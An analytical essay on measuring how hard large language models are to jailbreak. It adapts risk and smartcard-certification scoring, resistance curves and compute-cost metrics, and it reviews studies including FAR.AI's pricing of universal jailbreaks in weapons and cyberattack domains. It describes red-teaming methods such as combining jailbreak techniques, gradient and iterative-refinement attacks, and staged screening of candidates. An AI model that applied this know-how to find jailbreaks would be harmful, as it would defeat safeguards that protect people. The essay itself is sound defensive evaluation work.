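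Defenders of FAIR can partly answer this criticism. In its companion standard on risk analysis, the Open Group tells analysts to count actual attacks and losses where they can, and to estimate capability and resistance only when such data are missing or a control has changed. It also trains them to give ranges that reflect their uncertainty. An analyst imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 90% of the time. If the analyst prefers the wheel, the range is too narrow. This exercise discourages overconfidence but can't supply missing knowledge, and an honest analyst might end up with a range too wide to be useful.

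Anderson's remedy is to map the steps an attacker has to take and estimate the difficulty of each. That would suit a chatbot where an attacker has to get past a filter, then the model's refusal training, then a second filter on the reply. The estimates might still be guesses, but a tester could check them one at a time.

Motive is harder to assign to a single factor. Brockway wants FAIR to include how badly an attacker wants to succeed, arguing that data thieves run a business and will move on if an attack costs more than it earns. The Open Group does include something similar under probability of action, which depends on the gain, effort and risk of getting caught that attackers expect. But it also describes the most capable attackers as "determined", so motive affects both whether someone attacks and how long they keep going.

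This overlap is a problem because the Open Group assumes that the factors are independent. Suppose 900 novices and 100 experts attack a model in a year. All the novices fail and half the experts succeed, so susceptibility is 50 / 1,000 = 5%. The developer then announces better safeguards. This deters 800 of the novices, and only 40 of the 100 experts succeed. Susceptibility rises to 40 / 200 = 20%, even though fewer attacks succeed.

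### Rare attackers who usually succeed

In *How to Leverage Threat and Attack Intelligence in your Risk Assessments*, Brockway (2018) says that when a report rates threat capability as "high", FAIR treats a loss as less likely, because few people in the world have that much skill.

Under the formula, if resistance stays the same, a more capable attacker is at least as likely to exceed it as a less capable one. In the worked example, replacing the average community with the stronger one raised susceptibility from 20% to 86%.

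Brockway is right that skilled attackers are rare, but FAIR accounts for their rarity separately, in how often they attack. Suppose 980 novices and 20 experts each attack a model once in a year, with novices succeeding 1% of the time and experts 60%. The novices would cause about 10 losses and the experts 12. An analyst who ignored the experts because there are only 20 of them would miss more than half of the expected losses.

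Some of the disagreement may come from the word "high", which can describe the skill an attacker has or the skill an attack requires. Brockway also argues, correctly, that a complex attack is less likely to cause a loss because fewer people can carry it out. Brockway would add attack complexity to FAIR as a new factor, but the model already includes the skill an attack requires, under the name "resistance". An analyst who added the new factor without adjusting resistance would count the same difficulty twice.

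### Scoring attacks for product certification

Under Common Criteria, independent laboratories attack a product, and a certification body decides whether it passes. The laboratories rate each attack by its "attack potential", the effort needed to make it work. *Model the System from Adversary Viewpoint* (2014) defines attack potential in terms of expertise, resources and motivation, following the underlying international standard. In practice, evaluators give points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to the product and equipment that an attack requires, but not for motivation.

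More points mean a harder attack. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) gives the general point bands. Common Criteria's manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), lists what a product must resist at each of five levels of testing.

| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels that demand resistance up to this band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 3 |
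| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | none |

On the general scale, needing an expert adds 6 points and needing between a week and a month adds 4. An attack that needs both therefore scores at least 10, or enhanced-basic, even if the expert uses public information and ordinary equipment. A product with this weakness could pass at level 1 or 2 but would fail at level 3.

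Evaluators record weaknesses as "residual vulnerabilities" when exploiting them takes too much effort for them to affect the verdict. FMV, which certifies products in Sweden, requires evaluators to report only those in the next effort band up, because they usually won't have looked for anything harder. A pass therefore means the laboratory found no attack requiring less than a stated level of effort. FAIR's susceptibility instead depends on how many attackers can manage that level.

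### A fictional attack on a ferry ticket

Smartcard evaluators use a more detailed table, which scores the discovery of an attack separately from its use. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, calls these stages identification and exploitation. During identification, someone develops the attack, shows that it works and writes instructions. During exploitation, a different person follows those instructions on another card.

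Suppose a ferry company issues smartcards that store a passenger's balance. An expert spends three weeks finding a way to change the balance, using public information, 12 cards and €50,000 of laboratory equipment. Someone with moderate training then repeats the attack in an afternoon with the same type of equipment and three cards. The official table gives these points:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Using the attack | Points |
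|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | three weeks | 3 | one afternoon | 3 |
| Expertise | expert | 5 | proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | public | 0 | public | 0 |
| Access | 12 cards | 1 | 3 cards | 0 |
| Equipment | specialised | 3 | specialised | 4 |
| **Total** | | **12** | | **9** |

The attack scores 12 + 9 = 21. The general bands don't apply to this total because the general method has no separate stages and gives each factor points only once. An afternoon spent using the attack adds as many points as three weeks spent finding it, presumably because the attacker has to repeat the afternoon's work on every new card.

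If the expert had instead extracted a master key that works on every card the company has issued, the instructions would already contain the key. ENISA gives no points for the second stage in that case, so the total would fall from 21 to 12.

One person may work for weeks to find a universal jailbreak, but others can then copy it with almost no effort. ENISA assumes in its scoring that the finder shares everything, but acknowledges that rival criminal groups might not.

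For jailbreaks, reporting the two scores separately would be better than adding them. An attack that scores 12 for discovery and 0 for use has the same total as one that scores 3 and 9. The first is more dangerous once published, because anyone can then use it, while the second still requires effort from each new attacker.

### What would change for jailbreaks

Of the factors in the table, expertise applies most directly to jailbreaks. ENISA's "proficient" attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust its settings, while an "expert" can devise a new attack or adapt an old one to a new defence. The same distinction separates people who paste in a published jailbreak from those who can invent one. An attack that needs experts in strictly different fields gets a higher rating, worth 7 points in the first stage instead of 5. A plan that needed both a skilled jailbreaker and a trained chemist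 would get this rating.

The smartcard table would give AISI's ten-minute attack 0 points for time and its seven-hour attack 1 point. The expertise score would separate the two more clearly, because the team had to invent the slower attack but not the faster one. Even so, a table for jailbreaks would need more divisions between ten minutes and a working day than the smartcard table, which has only one, at an hour.

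ENISA measures access to a smartcard by how many cards an attacker needs, partly because some attacks work only some of the time and many others destroy the card. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the number of messages and accounts, and an attack that succeeds on 5% of attempts would receive more points than one that always works. This is a sensible way to score model B because the points reflect its randomness.

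How quickly a provider can cut off access also affects which attacks are practical. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys stop working within days of being reported lost, which makes a week-long attack useless. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack may be worth a year's work. A jailbreaker who needs to send a week of suspicious messages from one account has a similar problem to the attacker with the lost card, because the provider may close the account first. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep trying for much longer, because no provider can cut off access.

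Downloading the weights also gives an attacker detailed knowledge of the model. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) recommends treating an attacker with full knowledge as the worst case, but warns that testers often make mistakes when applying such attacks. A poorly executed attack can make a weak defence look strong. Outsiders may not know what filters a closed model has, and ENISA's grades for public, restricted and secret information would work there much as they do for smartcards.

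Equipment is the hardest factor to apply to language models. ENISA sorts it mainly by purchase price, with boundaries at €10,000 and €200,000, but an attacker can rent computing power by the hour. A program that writes jailbreaks may also let a novice do work that used to require an expert. ENISA lets evaluators count purpose-built software either as equipment or as the time and expertise that went into it, but they can't count it again in the second stage. Testers of language models would need a similar rule so that two teams didn't score the same program differently.

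Even with better categories, the points assigned to each would depend partly on convention. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* lists 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, while the example scale in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) gives 17. That difference alone can move an attack up by one or two bands. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* also rescored four steps of an attack as public knowledge grew, and three ratings changed, so scores should be recorded with the date they were assigned.

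A vaguer scale would probably be worse. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied DREAD, an older system with ratings out of ten, to jailbreaks. The eight ratings for how easily an attacker could exploit a jailbreak ranged only from 7 to 9 when the attacker couldn't see the model's internals, and from 5 to 8 when the attacker had full access. A developer can tell little from a 7 about who could carry out the attack, whereas another team can check a rating like "a proficient person in an afternoon".

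Laboratories may also miss attacks that outsiders would find. In the conference slides *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) contrasts certification laboratories, which have limited resources, with expert attackers worldwide, who face no such limits. He thinks laboratories do reasonably well on products for restricted settings but struggle to keep up when anyone can obtain the product. He offers no data, but his argument fits public chatbots well, since anyone can open an account and try to attack them.

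He also quotes a rule from the evaluators' manual of the time that evaluators at the two lowest levels needn't know specific conference papers or university theses. That exemption would be a serious mistake for jailbreaks, because researchers publish many of the strongest attacks in such papers, often with working code.

ENISA expects evaluators to spend no more than about three months attacking a smart card. They then estimate how long the easiest successful attack would take a real attacker, which may differ from the time they spent. They must justify any extrapolation beyond their own tests with measurements, and the developer can challenge the result. When evaluators find no attack, they have nothing to extrapolate from and can report only the effort they spent.

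## Success as a function of the attacker's effort

A resistance curve shows the probability that an attacker has succeeded after a given amount of effort. It can combine results from evaluators who break a product with results from evaluators who find no attack.

If *E* is the effort an attacker needs for a first success, the curve is

$$F(e)=P(E\le e)$$

Effort can be measured in attempts, hours, dollars or computation, as long as the axis is labelled. When *e* counts attempts at each request, *F*(1) is the ASR on the first attempt and *F*(10) is the ASR within ten. An ASR at a fixed budget is therefore one point on the curve. In the opening section, one target complied at the first attempt and the other at the tenth, so they have the same *F*(10) but differ at every earlier point.

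Two other quantities help to describe a curve. Median effort is the effort at which *F* reaches 50%. The hazard is the rate of success among attackers who have not yet succeeded:

$$h(e)=\frac{f(e)}{1-F(e)}$$

where *f*(*e*) is the slope of the curve at *e*. If effort is a number of attempts, the hazard is the chance that the next attempt works, given that all the earlier ones failed. An attacker who has failed fifty times and wonders whether to carry on needs to know the hazard. *F*(51) would not help him much, since it includes everyone who succeeded earlier.

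### Trials that end without a success

Suppose eight red-teamers with similar experience attack a chatbot, and each works until he succeeds or stops.

| Red-teamer | Hours spent | Result | Still trying just before | Estimated *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | success | 8 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 2 | success | 7 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | stopped | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | success | 5 | 40% |
| 5 | 6 | success | 4 | 55% |
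| 6 | 8 | stopped | 3 | 55% |
| 7 | 10 | stopped | 2 | 55% |
| 8 | 10 | stopped | 2 | 55% |

The four attackers who succeeded took 3.25 hours on average. Reporting only this average would make the chatbot look weak, because it would leave out 31 hours of failed work.

The other four results are censored. Red-teamer 3 would have needed more than three hours, but nobody knows how many more. Counting him as a failure at ten hours would be wrong, since he never tried for that long, and dropping him would discard the fact that three hours weren't enough. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate from medical statistics, which counts each person for as long as he took part. Just before the four-hour mark, the estimated chance of not having succeeded was 75%, and five people were still trying. One of them succeeded at four hours, which lowers that chance to 75% × 4/5 = 60%, so *F*(4) is 40%.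 The median effort is six hours.

The estimate is fair only if red-teamers stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success, such as having to catch a train. If red-teamer 3 left because he had run out of ideas, he was less likely to succeed than those who stayed, and the curve is too high.

When nobody succeeds, the estimated curve stays at zero until the testers stop, with no estimate beyond that point. Even the zero is uncertain, because if ten red-teamers each had a 26% chance of success within ten hours, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty. A claim that testers found no jailbreak should therefore include how many people tested and how long each of them worked.

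### Effort in cryptography and computer security

Cryptographers have long rated a cipher by its work factor, the computing effort an attacker needs to break it. For simple locks, the whole curve can be calculated. Someone guessing a four-digit PIN without repeats has *F*(*e*) = *e*/10,000 and a median effort of 5,000 guesses. The hazard rises from one in 10,000 on the first guess to one in 1,000 after 9,000 failures. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, point out that the guesser could sell the list of failed guesses to another attacker, who would then need less effort.

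Littlewood and his colleagues wanted to measure computer security the way engineers measure reliability, as the probability of running for a given time without a failure. Governments then rated systems mainly by their design and development, which did not show how well the systems resisted attack in use. But time was the wrong variable for security, since a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. They instead used the attacker's effort, which combines money, time, experience and ability. They also separated the chance of a breach at a given effort from the rate at which attackers expend that effort, much as FAIR separates susceptibility from the frequency of attacks.

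They saw reasons for the hazard to move in either direction. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, so the hazard should fall as those ideas run out. They also learn from failure, which should raise it. If the two effects cancel, the hazard is a constant λ and the curve is

$$F(e)=1-e^{-\lambda e}$$

where the *e* on the right, raised to a power, is the mathematical constant 2.718. This curve eventually approaches 100%, but Littlewood and colleagues thought that some systems might have a chance of surviving even unlimited effort.

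A constant hazard also implies that a thousand attackers spending an hour each are as dangerous as one attacker spending a thousand hours, which has been doubted. The assumption matters for interpreting a result like Anthropic's, in which over 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak. With a constant hazard, 1,700 hours without a success would put the hazard below about 3/1,700 per hour with 95% confidence, and a 40-hour attack would have at most a 7% chance of success. But if a successful attack takes one person a hundred hours of accumulated insight, and no red-teamer worked for that long, the result would provide no evidence about whether such an attack is possible.

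Littlewood and Brocklehurst then joined researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden to collect data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment on 22 networked workstations that other people were using for their normal work. The researchers wanted 10 to 15 attackers and recruited final-year engineering students who worked with computers in their spare time. The students had ordinary user accounts, and nobody planted weaknesses for them to find. The researchers chose students of similar expertise because they didn't know how to include expertise in a measure of effort.

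Later experiments produced a tentative description of how an attack unfolds. In *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded their activities. The data suggested three phases. Breaches were rare and mostly lucky in the learning phase, much more likely in the standard attack phase, and less likely again in the innovative phase, when attackers had to find new methods. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) reports that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, which is consistent with a constant breach rate.

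The three phases together would give an S-shaped curve. Suppose the hazard is 1% an hour for the first five hours, 10% an hour for the next ten, and 1% an hour after that. About 5% of attackers succeed while learning, and 65% have succeeded by hour 15. After another 40 hours, the total is only 77%. A tester who saw only the middle phase and assumed its hazard would continue would have predicted 99%.

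Success may well follow a similar curve for a red-teamer who works through published jailbreaks and then has to invent one. Data on students attacking workstations in the 1990s is weak evidence for this, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate from the first few hours of a test.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the work factor to language models. They measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and report it in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. Passing a text through a model takes roughly

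$$2\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}$$

operations, where a token is a word or part of a word. The cost of an attack is the total for the target, for any second model that helps to write the prompts, and for the judge.

The team tested ten models with at most eight billion parameters against three attacks. The first uses the target's internal calculations to improve a string of characters, so it needs access to the weights. The second, iterative refinement, uses PAIR to rewrite the prompt. The third picks from ready-made templates. Each attack could make up to ten queries for each of 200 harmful requests, and the team repeated every test with ten random seeds.

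Their risk-compute curves plot the share of requests that succeeded within a query budget against the average computation spent under that budget. The first summary measure is the average computation at the smallest budget where success reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. If an attack doesn't reach that level within ten queries, the team records this value as infinite, although the result is really censored at that point. The second measure, average efficiency, divides the area under the curve by the total computation. That should give the curve's average height, which is a proportion, but the team reports it per TFLOP, so the published values seem to have been divided by computation twice.

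The table shows results for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) within ten queries, then the cost of reaching a 50% ASR.

| Parameters of target | Gradient attack | Iterative refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99%, 20.0 TFLOPs | 99%, 15.5 TFLOPs | 99%, 8.2 TFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 81%, 173.7 TFLOPs | 97%, 33.9 TFLOPs | 98%, 13.4 TFLOPs |
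| 7 billion | 73%, 399.7 TFLOPs | 97%, 38.9 TFLOPs | 94%, 22.8 TFLOPs |

Iterative refinement has almost the same attack success rate (ASR) against the two smaller models, 99% and 97%, but the larger of the two takes more than twice as much effort to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues wanted to expose this kind of difference.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the target. A larger model performs more operations for every answer, including its refusals, so if two models are jailbroken after the same number of queries, the larger one still looks stronger. This is clearest for the gradient attack, which uses nearly all of its compute to run the target, more than a hundred times per step. For a typical 100-token prompt, one step takes about 13 TFLOPs on the smallest Qwen2.5 and about 183 on the largest. The totals in the table therefore amount to about one and a half steps on the smallest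 model and two on the largest, although the FLOPs rose twentyfold. The larger model does seem to resist the gradient attack better, but the fall in ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence of that than the rise in FLOPs.

Model size explains less of the gap under iterative refinement. Generating a 250-token answer takes 0.25 TFLOPs with the smallest model and 1.5 with the middle one, so even ten answers would account for only 12.5 of the 18.4 TFLOPs between them. The rest probably reflects longer texts or extra rounds. The team recorded success only at certain budgets (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 queries), so if attacks on a model fall just short of 50% success at one budget, the model is assigned the compute of the next. Reporting the number of queries with the FLOPs would make it easier to see how much of a gain comes from resistance.

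The absolute totals are also hard to reconstruct. At the lengths the paper gives, a single call to its eight-billion-parameter judge model would take 29 to 35 TFLOPs, yet the paper reports that half of the requests succeed on the smallest model at 15.5 TFLOPs. The totals must either leave out the judge or count it differently, so they are safer to use for comparisons within the study than as estimates of the compute an attacker would need.

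These sums are too small to deter an attacker. A full run of iterative refinement, with 200 requests and up to ten queries each, took 30 to 60 minutes on one graphics card, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Doubling the computation would add less than 20 seconds to each request.

Someone who attacks a model through its provider's interface pays a subscription or a price per token, while the provider pays for the computation, so FLOPs don't directly measure what the attacker spends. If the provider switched to a model twice as large but equally easy to jailbreak, the provider's bill would rise and the risk-compute curve would shift to the right, but the attacker might pay the same as before. FLOPs are a fairer measure for a downloaded model, which the attacker runs himself.

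The curves still show where extra effort stops helping. When the team prepared the gradient attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent the resulting text to Qwen3-8B, success levelled off at about 15%. Littlewood and colleagues raised the possibility that a curve might never reach 100%. This result looks like such a case, but ten steps are too few to be sure.

The success curves of two models can also cross. Under iterative refinement, Qwen3-4B was at first harder to break than a version with extra safety training, but with more computation it became the easier of the two. Under the gradient attack, the version with extra safety training was weaker throughout. The attack's success rate against it reached 50% at 189 TFLOPs, but never reached 50% against the ordinary version. A resistance curve therefore describes a target under a particular attack, and an attacker who can choose among attacks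 will do at least as well as the most successful one at each level of effort.

### Repeating an attack a thousand times

Computation per query matters less for an attacker who only makes repeated attempts through an interface. His effort is the number of attempts, *N*, and his curve plots the ASR within *N* attempts against *N*. Measuring that curve up to a thousand attempts per request takes a lot of resources, so testers would like to predict it from a smaller sample.

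Giving every request the average chance per attempt would overestimate the attacker's success, since some requests are harder than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead let each request have its own fixed chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which the team used in a simulation, the average chance per attempt is 9.1%, and the two assumptions give very different predictions:

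| Attempts | Success if every request has a 9.1% chance | Success if requests differ | Chance that the next attempt works on a request still unbroken, if requests differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% | 0.04% |

The last column shows the hazard, which equals α/(α + β + *N*) after *N* failures. It falls even though no individual request has become harder.

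For large *N*, the share of requests that survive shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. Feng and colleagues use this to extend a curve measured over *n* attempts:

$$F(N)\approx 1-\big(1-F(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. Multiplying the attempts by ten leaves 40% × (1/10)<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 20%, unbroken, so the predicted success rate within 1,000 attempts is 80%. A larger α makes the curve rise faster. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is unambiguous.)

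The team compared its method with one that estimates each request's chance of success separately from the sample. That method errs in the opposite direction from a shared average, by underestimating the risk of repeated attempts. It gives a request that failed in all 100 sampled attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding, although the result is censored and a later attempt might succeed. If the true chance were one in 500 per attempt, at least one of a thousand attempts would succeed 86% of the time.

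Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two targets and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, then checked the prediction. Their method was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the simpler method by 12.04. In the worst of the twelve combinations, their method predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

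Estimating the effort needed for a given success rate was harder. In three cases, reaching 95% success took 484, 320 and 223 attempts, compared with predictions of 466, 382 and 197. The curve is nearly flat near 95%, so a small error in the predicted success rate produces a large error in the predicted number of attempts.

The experiment also showed that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini depended on the number of attempts, so testing each attack only once would have led defenders to prioritize the wrong one. An attack that makes random changes to the letters of a request was at first less successful than one that adds a specially generated ending. By 15 attempts it was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other attack, according to one of the judges.

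The method assumes that a request's chance of success never changes, so it doesn't apply to a red-teamer who learns from refusals or to a provider that closes accounts. The beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds, so it can't represent requests that a target would never answer. The predicted curve also includes the judge's mistakes. For the attack with random changes on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate within 1,000 attempts was 97.6% under one judge and 88.0% under the other, a gap larger than any of the method's own errors.

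### Adjusting the success rate for cost

A curve is awkward to put in a league table, so some researchers fold effort into one number. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, reduce the credit for each success according to how many extra calls to the target it took:

$$\text{score}=\max\left\{0,\;S-c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

*S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *K* is the number of calls after the first, and *N* is the maximum number of extra calls allowed. With *c* set to 0.2, a success at the last possible call still scores 0.8. The two targets from the opening section would score 100% and 80%.

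The paper counts calls because each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. This makes sense when the attacker reaches the model through the provider's interface, but less sense for the gradient attack, one of the three tested, because the attacker runs it on his own copy of the model, where no provider is watching.

In an experiment on three small open models, iterative refinement had attack success rates (ASRs) of 17%, 31% and 60%. The adjusted scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each is exactly four fifths of the ASR, so every success received the full penalty, whether it came early or late, and the adjusted score adds no information to the ASR for this attack.

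The penalty also depends on a limit that the tester chooses. Ten extra calls lower the score by 0.05 points if the limit is 20, but by only 0.0003 if it is 250. Raising the limit can therefore improve an attack's score even if the attack doesn't use the extra calls. Menon and Cheng recommend publishing the adjusted score alongside the ASR, but the number of calls each success took would be more informative than either.

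Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a ratio that is easier to interpret. TRACE is a defence that trains a model to look for signs of manipulation across a whole conversation before it answers. To measure how much harder this makes an attack, the team divides the average effort per request by the ASR:

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{average effort}}{\text{ASR}}$$

Effort per success is total effort divided by the number of successes. The eight red-teamers in the earlier table spent 44 hours and succeeded four times, so their effort per success is 11 hours. If the hazard is constant, this is the standard estimate of average effort, and it treats censored results correctly. If the hazard changes, the result depends on when the test ends. Had everyone stopped at four hours, it would have been 26/3 = 8.7 hours. The measure suits an attacker who cares about successes in general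 and moves on to another request when one fails. An attacker who needs one particular answer may put in that much effort and never get it.

Miah and colleagues then divide the cost with a defence by the cost without it. Across seven attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE multiplied the cost per success by 3.1 to 122. The highest figure is based on very few successes, because that attack's ASR fell from 86.7% (104 of 120 requests) to 1.7% (two requests). One more success would have cut the multiplier to about 81.

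The unit of effort also varies between attacks. It is a conversation turn for two attacks, and a fresh attempt, a round of searching or a reformulation of the request for others. The units cancel within each ratio, so it is reasonable to say that TRACE made one attack take 6 times as much effort and another 12 times as much. But these multipliers don't show which attack takes less effort to carry out.

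A further test in the same paper gives three points on a curve, and they are more revealing than the ratio. It used a single-message attack that discovers its own strategies:

| Target | *F*(3) | *F*(5) | *F*(10) | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 3.5 |
| The same with TRACE | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% | 8.0 |

The averages are consistent with counting every failure as ten attempts, in which case no defence could average more than ten. The hazard, or chance of success per attempt, is more informative. Without TRACE, it falls from about 31% over the first three attempts to 13% over the last five, as the easy requests run out. With TRACE, it stays between 4% and 6%, so the curve had not begun to level off when the test stopped. If that rate continued, the defended model would pass a 90% success rate at just under 50 attempts. The defence makes this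 attack about five times as long.

### Whether one axis can hold every kind of effort

Olovsson and colleagues began their experiment by asking how to combine skill, time, money and other resources into a single quantity. They wanted any two attackers with the same total to have the same chance of a breach, whatever mix of resources they used. No measure used on language models comes close to meeting that standard.

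Some conversions are straightforward. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that FLOPs can be converted to energy, GPU hours or dollars once we know the hardware and its price. Queries also have a price, but it doesn't include the risk that each query exposes the attacker. Sending a thousand messages might cost a few dollars and also get several of the attacker's accounts closed.

Hours of skilled work are harder to convert into a monetary cost. If an expert charges ten times as much as a novice, ten novice hours cost the same as one expert hour. But a novice who can't invent a new attack in ten hours may not manage it in a thousand, so equal spending can give very different chances of success. The conversion rate also changes as new tools replace expertise with computation, so a curve of success against expert hours goes out of date.

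Measures of attacker effort also tend to omit work done before the attack. A red-teamer who breaks a target in an hour may have spent months practising on similar ones, or may have copied someone else's method. If timing starts at the first message, the recorded effort is an hour in both cases.

One approach is to draw a separate curve for each kind of attacker and measure effort in the resource likely to run out first. That resource is queries for a user whose account the provider may close, computation for someone running a downloaded model on a laptop, and usually skilled workers' time for a professional team. For each curve, evaluators should also report how much of the other resources the attacker had, since ten queries from an expert with a week to prepare are not comparable with ten from an unprepared novice.

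Money is the best common measure of effort for attackers who can buy everything else they need, such as a government or a rich criminal group. The dollar price of a universal jailbreak is a fairly good measure of how hard it is for them to get one, but not of how hard it is for a lone attacker who has plenty of time and no one to hire.

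## What it costs to find a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) is the most detailed attempt to express a model's resistance as a price. In July, the researchers attacked four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. On average, they spent about $58 per universal jailbreak found for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

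Universal jailbreaks were priced because an attacker pays for the search only once. If he spends $58 finding one and uses it for 200 requests, the search costs him 29 cents per request.

A jailbreak counted as universal if it met FAR.AI's 75% threshold in any one of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

### Choosing and testing the candidates

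The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves. The others disguise the request, make the model more willing to comply, or press for more detail after its first answer. The team tested 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations.

A program picked 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer chose the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice. But the red-teamer had to use the 23 basic techniques about equally often and did not tailor the combinations to any model. All 1,500 were static attacks, though some included a second message written in advance.

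Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for technical information with little use except to cause harm, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half openly stated a harmful aim. A jailbreak that succeeded on every openly harmful request would still have to succeed on half of the technical ones to reach 75%. The team also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none of them, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered one, and Grok 4.5 answered 15.

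Trying every candidate jailbreak on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts across the four models. The team therefore tested in three stages and dropped weak candidates early, separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 |

The first stage takes few resources and is lenient. A candidate that succeeds on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing it, while one that succeeds on 25% has about an 11% chance of passing. The later stages filter out the weak candidates that pass by chance.

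### A judge that misses successes

The judge, a language model called GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on compliance, relevance, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two scales and at least 0.5 on the third. FAR.AI's red-teamers then labelled 600 answers by hand. By their final labels, the judge counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes.

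The false alarms hardly matter here, because a useless candidate would get credit for only about two of the 72 requests, far short of the 54 needed to score 75%. The misses matter more. If the judge made errors at these rates on every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach that score. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes and raised no false alarms, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67% on average.

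The error rates must vary between jailbreaks, because ten of the red-teamer's candidates qualified as universal in biology against an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the effective threshold was probably well above 75%, so the published counts are probably too low.

The judge may also have missed more than 23.6% of successes in the full test. For Grok and Gemini, the labelled sample contained roughly equal numbers of answers the judge had marked as successes and as failures, and 28% of those marked as failures were actually successes. If the judge marked most answers in the full test as failures, as seems likely, the missed successes would make up a larger share of all successes.

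Neither the judge nor the labellers checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The answers that a universal jailbreak produces in this test are specific enough for an expert to check, but some may be wrong.

### Building the price term by term

Timm and colleagues model an attacker who goes through the candidates in random order. He tries each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Otherwise he continues to 103 requests, and stops searching at the first candidate that succeeds on at least 75% of them. His expected spending is

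$$\text{price}=c\times\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{V}{W}\times D$$

where *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that pass the eight-request screen, and *V* is the number of candidates. *W* is the number expected to pass both the screen and the longer confirmation, and *D* is a correction for near-duplicates.

The figure of 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is meant to be large enough to distinguish a jailbreak that succeeds on 85% of requests from one that succeeds on 75%, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one.

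Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, 20 would pass both tests, and the correction for near-duplicates is 2.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per candidate | 8 + 0.1 × 95 | 17.5 |
| Cost per candidate | 17.5 × $0.02 | $0.35 |
| Candidates tried | 1,000 / 20 | 50 |
| Cost before correction | 50 × $0.35 | $17.50 |
| Price | $17.50 × 2 | $35 |

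An attacker who skipped the screen and tried every candidate on 103 requests would pay about $206, so most of the saving comes from dropping bad candidates early.

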